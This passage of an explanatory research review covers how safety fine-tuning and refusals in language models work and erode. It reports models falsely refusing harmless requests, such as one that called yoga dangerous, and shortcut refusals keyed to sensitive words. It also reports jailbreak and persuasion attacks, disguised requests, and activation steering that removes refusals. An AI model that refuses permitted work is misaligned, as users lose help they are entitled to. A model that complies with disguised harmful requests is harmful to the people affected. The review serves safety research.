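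The preference version uses direct preference optimization. The model being trained writes 50 candidate replies to each prompt, and two other models score each reply for helpfulness (r) and harmfulness (c). A reply counts as harmless if c is negative, with a small tolerance. The preferred reply is the harmless one with the lowest r × c, which favours helpful and clearly safe replies over terse refusals. The rejected reply is usually the most harmful candidate. The researchers drop a prompt if none of its 50 replies is safe enough, which happened with 34% of prompts for one model and about 11% for two others, so the method skips many of the cases where the model most needs training.

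The main imitation experiment compared three kinds of safety reply. "Fixed" replies came from a small stock of refusals. "Original" replies were whatever the instruction-tuned model wrote when given the harmful prompt normally. The third kind came from NEST. The experiment trained each base model on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with one kind of reply, and then on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts that received a harmful reply before and after the Alpaca training. The fifth column gives the share of safe replies after that training divided by the share before it, and the sixth gives the original model's perplexity on the safety-trained model's replies.

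| Model | Safety replies | Harmful before | Harmful after | Safety kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% | 5.4 |
| | Original | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% | 2.4 |
| | NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% | 30.0 |
| | Original | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% | 7.4 |
| | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% | 38.4 |
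| | Original | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% | 6.5 |
| | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% | 3.6 |

NEST ended with the fewest harmful replies in every model, and fixed refusals with the most. In Qwen, NEST finished ahead only because it started so far ahead. Its harmful replies rose by 30 points, more than with either alternative. Llama gives the clearest evidence that NEST is retained better, since the three versions started within seven points of each other and finished 19 points apart. In all three models, the original replies also lasted better than the fixed ones even though many of them were refusals. Some variety and some connection to the request therefore seem to help, and refusals need not be removed altogether.

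After training on 1,000 fixed refusals, the three models still gave harmful replies to between 24% and 49% of the AdvBench prompts, so they had not learned to refuse reliably even before the Alpaca stage. This is a reason for caution, because better-learned refusals might last longer.

NEST's advantage on Llama held up on different data. After training on about 7,500 school maths problems, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 61% to 16% for the version with fixed refusals, and from 68% to 34% for the NEST version. However, NEST didn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On XSTest, both versions refused between 9% and 10% of the harmless prompts and about 76% of the harmful ones. Rationale-only training, by contrast, sharply reduced false refusals. NEST may not have done so because these models made few to begin with.

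Adding safety recovery examples, the remedy for shallow alignment, didn't improve NEST's final result in any of the three models. With fixed refusals, adding these examples changed the final rates by only one or two points.

### Smaller gains from preference training

Preference training produced smaller differences. The comparison models learned from the preference pairs supplied with a public dataset.

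| Model | Preference pairs | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Dataset | 0.1% | 75.4% |
| | NEST | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| | NEST | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| | NEST | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Mistral's result is the most striking because a nearly perfect score before release did not prevent harmful replies later. The model gave almost none after safety training, but after further training on harmless data, it gave them to more than 70% of the prompts, whichever pairs it had learned from.

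A smaller experiment on Alpaca-7B tested the role of perplexity more directly. It used one pool of safe candidate replies and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred one. After further training, 58.6% of the model's replies were harmful when the rule chose the most probable safe reply, and 65.8% when it chose the least probable. A random choice gave 61.0% and NEST's own rule 60.8%, so NEST's scoring of helpfulness and harm added nothing measurable here. All these models were much safer than the Alpaca-7B in the table, so only the differences between the rules are informative. The seven-point gap between the most and least probable replies supports the idea that probable replies last longer, though the two sets may also have differed in length or content.

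Across the imitation experiments, higher perplexity correlated with a larger rise in harmfulness. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 for each model and dataset, but fell to 0.28 when the researchers pooled all the results. They describe perplexity as a rough screening tool and don't claim that it causes forgetting.

### The loss that wording doesn't explain

Guo and colleagues offer a different account, in which harmless training breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They translated the model's activations at each layer into scores for possible first tokens. After harmless training, scores for refusing tokens still rose through the layers, but scores for complying tokens rose higher. When they replaced the final layer's activation with one from the model before that training, the preference for refusing almost fully returned. This last result supports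 their account less than it seems to, because the final layer's activation directly determines the next token, so replacing it is close to replacing the output.

In Guo and colleagues' recovery experiment, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful replies back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples. They conclude that the model had kept its knowledge of harm and lost only the route to a refusal. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly describes the safety behaviours as "not erased but shifted". But quick recovery also fits the outlier account, since a model can relearn a fixed refusal in a few steps. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the restored model still answers harmless requests that sound harmful.

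The choice of harmless training data also affects how often a model later gives harmful replies. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, the Llama model's rate of harmful replies reached 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that a model isn't protected even if its first updates avoid conflicting with safety, because the curvature of the training objective gradually bends later updates toward directions that affect safety.

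The wording of the safety replies therefore explains only part of the problem. After further imitation training, models given NEST's responses in place of fixed refusals produced harmful replies 16 to 19 percentage points less often, partly because they were safer before that training began. Changing the preference pairs reduced the rate by 2 to 4 points. Even with NEST, the six models gave harmful replies to between 46% and 84% of the prompts. All six had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for a leading commercial model.

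## Does a model judge harm internally even when its refusal is formulaic?

Guo and colleagues' account of lost safety assumes that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. If recognition and refusal are separate, the wording of a refusal is poor evidence of what the model computed before writing it. Researchers testing this in the activations of open models found a signal of harm that is partly distinct from the signal to refuse, though models seem to differ in how much their refusals depend on the harm signal.

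### Finding a direction

A model's activations form a list of several thousand numbers for each token at each layer. To find a direction for some property, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in that property. They average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, then subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean for harmful prompts) − (mean for harmless prompts)

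In an example with invented values, each list has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with a mean of (5, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt at (5, 4) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 along this direction. The harmful mean scores 7.8 and the harmless mean 2.8, so the new prompt looks more like the harmful ones. Researchers can also steer the model by adding v to its activations while it runs, which would move a harmless prompt from (2, 2) to (5, 6).

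But if the model refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one, the two sets differ both in harm and in whether the model is about to refuse. Suppose the first number tracks harm and the second tracks refusal. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then mixes the two, and we can't tell this from these four prompts.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions at the chat template's closing markers, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful requests.

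With the direction added, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model start refusing, after which the model supplied a matching reason. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the models normally refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones.

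### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. They collected harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, all plainly worded, and compared the activations for these with those for requests the model had handled correctly.

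They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which is the final closing marker of the chat template. The model has processed the full request by both points. The researchers had noticed that refusal depended heavily on the closing markers, as Leong and colleagues also found, and wanted to know what changed between the two positions.

| Mistake | Resembles at the end of the request | Resembles at the end of the prompt |
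|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful requests that the model refused | Harmless requests that the model answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless requests that the model answered | Harmful requests that the model refused |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and, at the end of the prompt, by what the model was about to do. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. The error in such a false refusal arises after the model has recognised that the request is harmless.

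The groups probably don't reflect alarming vocabulary alone. Harmless requests that a model refuses often sound harmful, so grouping by vocabulary should have put them with the harmful requests. The groups could still partly reflect other regularities, such as the style of the harmful prompts.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, they found that the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1. The separation depends on the layer, however. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers.

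*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harmfulness direction may vary by type of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. One would expect this if a model distinguishes several kinds of harm but responds to them all with much the same sentence.

### A question that reverses the usual reply

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so a refusal alone can't show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test they call reply inversion. After each request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm, and tell it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm then leads to an agreeable word instead of the usual refusal.

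The presentation by Zhao and colleagues illustrates the pattern with a request about making a cake and another about making a bomb:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction reverses the model's answer for both requests, which suggests that this direction affects its assessment. Adding the refusal direction doesn't change the answer about the cake. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the model's underlying judgment of harm didn't change either.

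The bomb example weakens that inference. Adding the refusal direction there changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but a push toward refusal is unlikely to have made the bomb seem harmless. More likely, the direction favours negative words whatever the question, in which case it would produce "No" for the cake whether or not the model's judgment had changed. The test does show that the refusal direction is not simply a signal of harm, since such a signal should have produced "Certainly" in both cases.

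A reader of the researchers' online summary raised a related objection. The researchers had plotted the share of "No" answers as a "refusal rate", but a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it, so the refusal direction didn't seem to have caused a real refusal. The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers and explained that the prompt allowed only two replies. They said the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and suggested that it may work in a shallow way, by directly producing words associated with refusal. They left open whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer.

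If they are right, the refusal direction is close to an internal counterpart of the stock sentence. The yoga reply can then be read as a refusal that came first, followed by a rationale the model wrote to fit it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a later replication of reply inversion, with mixed results. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on the Llama model, which matched the size of the shift and compared it with random directions, the harm direction reversed no answers. The evidence that the direction changes a model's judgment is therefore stronger for some models than for others.

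### Many kinds of refusal with one effect

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is incomplete or assumes the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, incomplete questions, and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse.

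The directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. Directions for safety-related refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for refusals due to incomplete questions or missing abilities.

Adding each of the 11 directions to the model had nearly the same effect, however. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Whichever direction they added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy stayed close to 50% because refusals rose by about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. Two other models behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect.

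A push strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything would hide any differences between the directions. But refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together when the researchers used weaker pushes.

The style of the refusal did vary. One direction led the model to stress that it wasn't human, another to express confusion in a few words, and others to give moral judgments or professional disclaimers. To look for the cause, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a small number of active features. A small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, and many others were active in only one or a few.

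Refusals with different wording can therefore all come from one general tendency to refuse, so varied wording isn't evidence that the model judged each request separately. But steering only shows what happens after researchers impose that tendency, not what normally makes a model refuse one request and answer another.

### Using the harm signal as a detector

Zhao and colleagues found that some disguised harmful requests weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. They therefore built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies each request by whether the model's activations are closer to those for harmful or harmless requests, regardless of how the model replies.

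Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard correctly identified 75% of harmful requests to Qwen2 that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to detect harmful content, identified 17.8%. This is one of Latent Guard's best results, and the researchers describe its performance across different attacks as comparable to or better than Llama Guard's. A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on these requests, since they were all harmful. Latent Guard evidently doesn't flag everything, because it was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

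Further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions left their internal harm signal largely unchanged. This supports Guo and colleagues' account.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues later developed the idea in *LLM Safety From Within*, building a harm detector from features across a model's layers. Earlier guard models had used only the last layer.

### A signal can be present without being used

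A detector like Latent Guard shows that researchers can extract information about harm from a model's activations, but the model's refusals may not depend on that information. Each later layer responds to some patterns in the activations and very little to others, so a signal might affect the answer to a direct question about harm but have no effect on refusal. To find out whether a signal affects refusal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether refusal changes too.

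Reblitz-Richardson studied moral information in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of training. A simple classifier could distinguish moral from neutral content in the activations with 100% accuracy at all 25 stages examined. Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether refusal depended on this information.

It used 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. For instance, one request might ask for help embezzling money from an employer, and its partner for help managing the employer's money honestly. While the model processed one request, Reblitz-Richardson replaced activations with those from its partner and measured the change in two internal signals, one for refusal and one for a moral verdict. The next step was to replace only the part of the activations that lay along k directions associated with moral content:

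R(k) = (effect of replacing k directions) / (effect of the full replacement)

| Moral directions replaced (k) | R for the moral verdict | R for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As more moral directions were added, the effect on the verdict kept growing, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after the third. Replacing a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as the effect of replacing any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm, and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

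The figures don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. If the harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect, most of it comes from something the experiment doesn't identify, possibly surface cues. The gap between the verdict and refusal is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for a direct measure of it (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. OLMo-3 is an unusual model to study. It refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a test of harmful intent, so the experiment measured internal signals more than actual refusals.

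The other three models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the moral directions had about the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on the verdict (0.79), and the harm direction alone had an effect of 0.59. Refusal in that model seems to use much of the same information as an explicit moral judgment. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal depended on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to tell how much more. The evidence for gpt-oss-20b is only a correlation. Its refusal direction resembled the harm direction (cosine 0.49) more than it resembled the rest of the moral content (0.13).

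These differences matter because the models' refusals may look equally formulaic. The same short apology could be based on a broad assessment of harm in Llama-3.1-8B and a much narrower one in OLMo-3.

### What safety training adds

Models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests to some extent before safety training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to each of three base models. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

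The researchers also took the refusal direction from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B and added it to the corresponding base models. The base models then refused at least 88% of the harmful instructions. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

The two base models may have learned part of that mechanism from other chatbots. Both came out when ChatGPT's refusals were already common on the internet. Commenters on the study also noted that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe material from its pretraining text, and that the next version of Qwen was trained on synthetic text and examples of instruction-following. A base model might therefore have picked up the stock refusal before its own safety training began.

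ChatGPT text in the training data can't explain all of these refusals, because LLaMA 1 7B learned from text collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralising explanations. The refusal directions also transferred less well between these two versions, so chat training may have changed the mechanism. Pythia 12B, trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, refused 13% of the harmful instructions.

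In OLMo-3, safety training seems to have built much of the refusal mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the finished model's refusal direction and its nearest equivalent in the base model. Chance would rarely produce a value above 0.07, so the base model had a weak precursor. The model's moral directions changed much less in later training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.76 between the directions before and after it.

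The training method also affects where refusal happens in a model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models to refuse using three separate methods: imitating example replies, imitating replies preceded by reasoning about safety, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle or later layers after plain imitation or preference training, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

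The versions also differed in how often they refused XSTest's harmless prompts:

| Base model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The two imitation methods used the same prompts, so the reasoning, or the replies that came with it, must have caused most of the difference in their results. Preference training used a different set of examples, which could explain part of its result. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed refusals with unusual wording. Even so, plain imitation produced the most false refusals in every model, in line with Kim and Kim's results.

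These studies are evidence against the claim that a safety-trained model has only a refusal template. Such a model contains information about harm, some of it from pretraining, and can often use it to answer a direct question. It is more plausible that a template is all that safety training adds. Training on stock refusals may leave the model's knowledge of harm mostly unchanged and teach a reply that depends on only part of that knowledge. The decision to refuse could then also depend on surface cues, such as the alarming words whose shared direction Zhang and colleagues measured.

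### Training the two signals to move together

If the weak point is the link between recognising harm and refusing, strengthening it should reduce both harmful answers and false refusals. Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to do this. For each training prompt, they measure p_harm, the cosine between the activations at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction. They measure p_ref in the same way for the refusal direction, at the closing markers. On harmful prompts, training minimises

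max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target value. Suppose that m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1. The harm signal is already strong enough and adds nothing to the loss, while the refusal signal adds 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes down any positive signal of either kind.

HARC applies similar losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Chua and colleagues had found that a harm signal often appeared while a model was writing a harmful answer, even if the signal had been weak when the model read the request. By then, the model was usually committed to answering, as the work on shallow alignment would predict.

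The table compares HARC with ordinary imitation training on the same prompts. The second column gives the average success rate across four kinds of attack, and the last two columns give refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest and another test, CoCoNot.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
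| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Imitation training and HARC both used refusals with openings such as "I'm sorry". Imitation training made the models safer but raised false refusals, while HARC made them safer still and lowered false refusals on XSTest. Training on stock refusals therefore doesn't have to increase false refusals, provided that other parts of the training control when the model uses them.

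The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking the two signals. HARC also includes a term, which imitation training lacked, that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. That term could prevent new false refusals, though it would hardly reduce them below the original level. The formula also treats the two signals separately, so training can satisfy it by making both strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones, without making refusal depend on the harm signal. The harmfulness and refusal directions did become more alike in the layers that HARC trained, which is consistent with a closer link.

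HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that is already there. Harmful requests disguised as programming tasks produced little signal of harm or refusal when the models read them, and HARC lowered the success rate of this attack only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen. The models seem to have complied with these requests because they didn't recognise the harm.

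## Does reasoning before answering replace the shortcut with judgment?

HARC did little for requests that the models failed to recognise as harmful while reading them. A model that writes before it answers has more chances to notice the harm. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, work through the request in a written chain of thought before they reply. Developers can train the chain of thought as well as the reply, so a refusal no longer has to come first. Kim and Kim's experiments give some reason to expect an improvement, since their Llama model made fewer false refusals when it discussed the request before declining.

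### Training a model on a written policy

The best-known method of this kind is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its o-series models in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI blamed earlier failures on models having to answer immediately and having to infer the rules from labelled examples instead of reading the rules themselves. Mu and colleagues, for instance, wrote rules for scoring the model's replies but never showed those rules to the model.

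The training has five steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it prompts from known safety categories and put the policy for that category in the system prompt. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by a reply.
3. A judge model that can read the policy scores the results, and developers discard the poor ones.
4. They delete the policy text and train the model to imitate the remaining reasoning and replies.
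5. In a final stage, the model earns rewards from the same judge for new replies.

Deleting the policy text in step 4 is a large part of what makes the model learn the policy. If s is the policy text, x the request, c the reasoning and y the reply, the examples come from P(c, y | s, x), but training raises P(c, y | x). Without s, the model can predict the reasoning well only if it has learned the policy and can tell which part applies. A memorised sentence isn't enough, because the reasoning changes with the request. The reasoning could still become boilerplate, with the topic of each request slotted into a few standard phrases.

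In an example that OpenAI published, a user disguises a request for an untraceable way to take payments for an adult website. The o1 model's reasoning identifies the request and includes the point that running such a site may be legal. It then classifies the request as one for help with a crime, which the policy forbids, because the user wants to hide from the police. The model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." The reply alone looks like a canned refusal, but the reasoning before it is specific to the request.

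When OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 had the best combination of answering harmless prompts from XSTest and resisting attacks built on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. This was notable in December 2024 because models that refused more harmful prompts had usually refused more harmless ones too. But o1 was also a new kind of model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the policy training and how much from being able to reason.

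The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that the attacks in these tests had been designed for models that don't reason about a policy, and he expected new attacks aimed at the reasoning. He thought the method worked well for everyday content rules but only helped a model avoid mistakes within a fixed written framework. One of his readers asked how a rule against some outcome applies when an action has only a small chance of causing it. A model using Anthropic's list of factors, which includes the probability and severity of harm, would have to weigh that chance, but a model could carefully apply a content policy without ever doing so.

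### What remains of the original model

OpenAI hasn't released o1's weights or training data, so independent researchers have studied imitations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists two public datasets of safety reasoning, SafeChain and STAR-1, that follow a similar plan. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers and six ordinary chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as students. A teacher read the policy and wrote reasoning and a reply. The student learned to produce both without the policy.

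Learning to reason this way made the students safer. An attack that keeps revising its wording succeeded 68% of the time against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 18% of the time after the training. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate fell from 88% to 68%. The larger teachers wrote fewer harmful replies themselves, but some improved their students' safety less than smaller teachers did.

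The student models also kept giving harmful replies, usually with reasoning attached. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight replies to each harmful prompt, and many prompts that had produced a harmful reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. Replies based on a settled judgment of the request shouldn't vary this much from one try to the next.

The researchers trace the harmful replies to the original model. The student's token probabilities and activations were both closer to the original model's on harmful replies than on safe ones. Picking, from eight replies, the one on which the two models' activations differed most reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests.

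There is a simpler explanation for the similarity, though. The original models complied with many of these requests, so any reply that complies will resemble theirs, whatever caused it. Ordinary helpful answers should resemble theirs too, and one result suggests that they do. When the researchers picked replies by token probabilities instead of activations, scores fell by 30% on school maths and 36% on general knowledge. The measure seems to detect the original models' helpfulness in general, only some of which is harmful. Under either explanation, the models keep much of their old behaviour after learning to reason before answering.

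### Shortcuts in the reward stage

*DeShortcut-Align* looks at what reasoning models learn from rewards, using open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and each reply gets a reward R. Training then makes replies more or less likely according to their advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If four replies get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four get 1, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing more from that prompt.

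The researchers tracked the reward, the false refusal rate and how much more often the model handled harmful prompts safely with the chat template than without it (here called the template gap). All three rose in the first 40 steps of training, when the model seemed to be learning to refuse whenever the template was present. Between steps 40 and 100, the template gap narrowed and the reward was already near its maximum, but false refusals kept rising. The researchers interpret this as a switch from relying on the template to relying on sensitive words, such as "exploit". After step 100, the reward levelled off near 1 and the training signal shrank, so a model that relied on these cues had little left to learn from, even if it had never learned to assess what the user intended.

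The first phase fits the dependence on templates that other researchers found in earlier chat models. The explanation of the second phase is more of a guess, because false refusals would also rise in a model that simply grew more reluctant to answer any prompt, regardless of its wording. Safety training also did not create the template gap in every case. In Qwen3-4B, the gap was already 13.8 points before safety training and was 13.5 points after ordinary reward training.

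To counter both cues, the researchers added two kinds of counterfactual example. One keeps the sensitive words but changes the correct decision, and the other hides the template without changing the correct decision. To find the words that most influenced refusal, they hid one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed. GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests that kept those words but had a different purpose, such as defending a computer system instead of attacking it. A model that refuses these requests loses reward.

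For the template, they blocked the model's attention to the template tokens, so that only the request itself could influence the reply. If X is the full prompt and X′ is the same prompt with the template hidden, the imitation version minimises

−log P(y | X) − α log P(y | X′)

where y is the desired reply and α sets the weight of the second term. The reward version adds a similar term, but only for replies that a judge has scored as safe.

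The table compares ordinary reward training with the counterfactual version. The last column averages false refusals over XSTest, OKTest and a third test.

| Model | Training | Harmful prompts handled safely | Template gap (points) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 46.4% | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| | Ordinary reward | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| | Counterfactual | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% |
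| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 60.9% | −1.3 | 3.0% |
| | Ordinary reward | 99.5% | 11.7 | 42.3% |
| | Counterfactual | 95.0% | 3.7 | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 70.8% | 13.8 | 12.3% |
| | Ordinary reward | 99.6% | 13.5 | 34.0% |
| | Counterfactual | 98.3% | 5.4 | 18.7% |

Counterfactual training roughly halved false refusals but lowered safety by one to five points. All three models still refused more harmless prompts than they had before any safety training, and the 7B model refused 31%, up from 2%. These models wrote out their reasoning throughout, so reasoning alone didn't prevent false refusals.

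Tests of each part alone suggest that the two cues can substitute for each other. When the 7B model trained with the harmless look-alikes but not the hidden templates, false refusals fell from 74% to 29%, but the template gap doubled from 6.5 to 12.9 points. Once sensitive words no longer predicted the reward, the model depended more on the template. Hiding the template without adding look-alikes cut the gap to 2.6 points but left false refusals at 70%.

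The choice of words mattered less than the theory implies. With imitation training, look-alikes built around the influential words reduced the 7B model's false refusals from 49% to 28%. Look-alikes built around randomly chosen words reduced them to 35%, though with a greater loss of safety. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as Xue and colleagues also found in models that don't reason.

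### Harm that the request does not state

A model that judges harm should also refuse when the wording doesn't reveal the harm. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), using 100 harmful aims and 15 models available in late 2025. In the control condition, the input states the harmful request outright. In the others, no single passage states it, and the model can infer the aim only by combining information from several places. Every condition ends with the same neutral question.

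A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how fully it served the harmful aim, and the researchers counted only a 5 as unsafe. The safety rates below are therefore generous, since replies that partly served that aim count as safe. The ranges cover three ways of distributing the information.

| Length of input | Safe replies, harm stated | Safe replies, harm inferred |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 100% | 52–60% |
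| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 40–46% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 40–45% |

The averages combine very different results. With no added text, GPT-5.2 replied safely to 85% of the inferred requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 8%, although both replied safely to every stated request.

Fu and colleagues tested whether the models gave unsafe replies because they failed to put the information together. They built harmless tasks with the same structure and checked whether the model arrived at the right aim. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so at least 95% of the time at every input length. On the most demanding harmful version, with 64,000 tokens of input, only 40% of its replies were safe. The model could evidently combine the information, though success on the harmless tasks doesn't prove that it understood each harmful one.

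More reasoning helped considerably. Users can set how much gpt-oss reasons, and at 16,000 tokens gpt-oss-20b gave safe replies 7% of the time with low effort, 60% with medium and 76% with high. In 73% of all replies at low effort and 13% at high effort, the model combined the information but never identified the result as harmful. In another 20% at low effort and 10% at high effort, it warned about the harm and then helped anyway.

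This is some of the best evidence that written reasoning can affect a model's decision, since the input was the same at every level of effort. It doesn't show how the reasoning helps. While reasoning, a model may state a harmful aim that the input only implied, and it could then react to its own text as crudely as it reacts to a user's.

Fu and colleagues also tried two safety training methods designed for reasoning models, each starting from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One used STAR-1, the dataset modelled on deliberative alignment, and the other was SafePath.

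| Version | Safe, harm stated | Safe, harm inferred | XSTest harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePath | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

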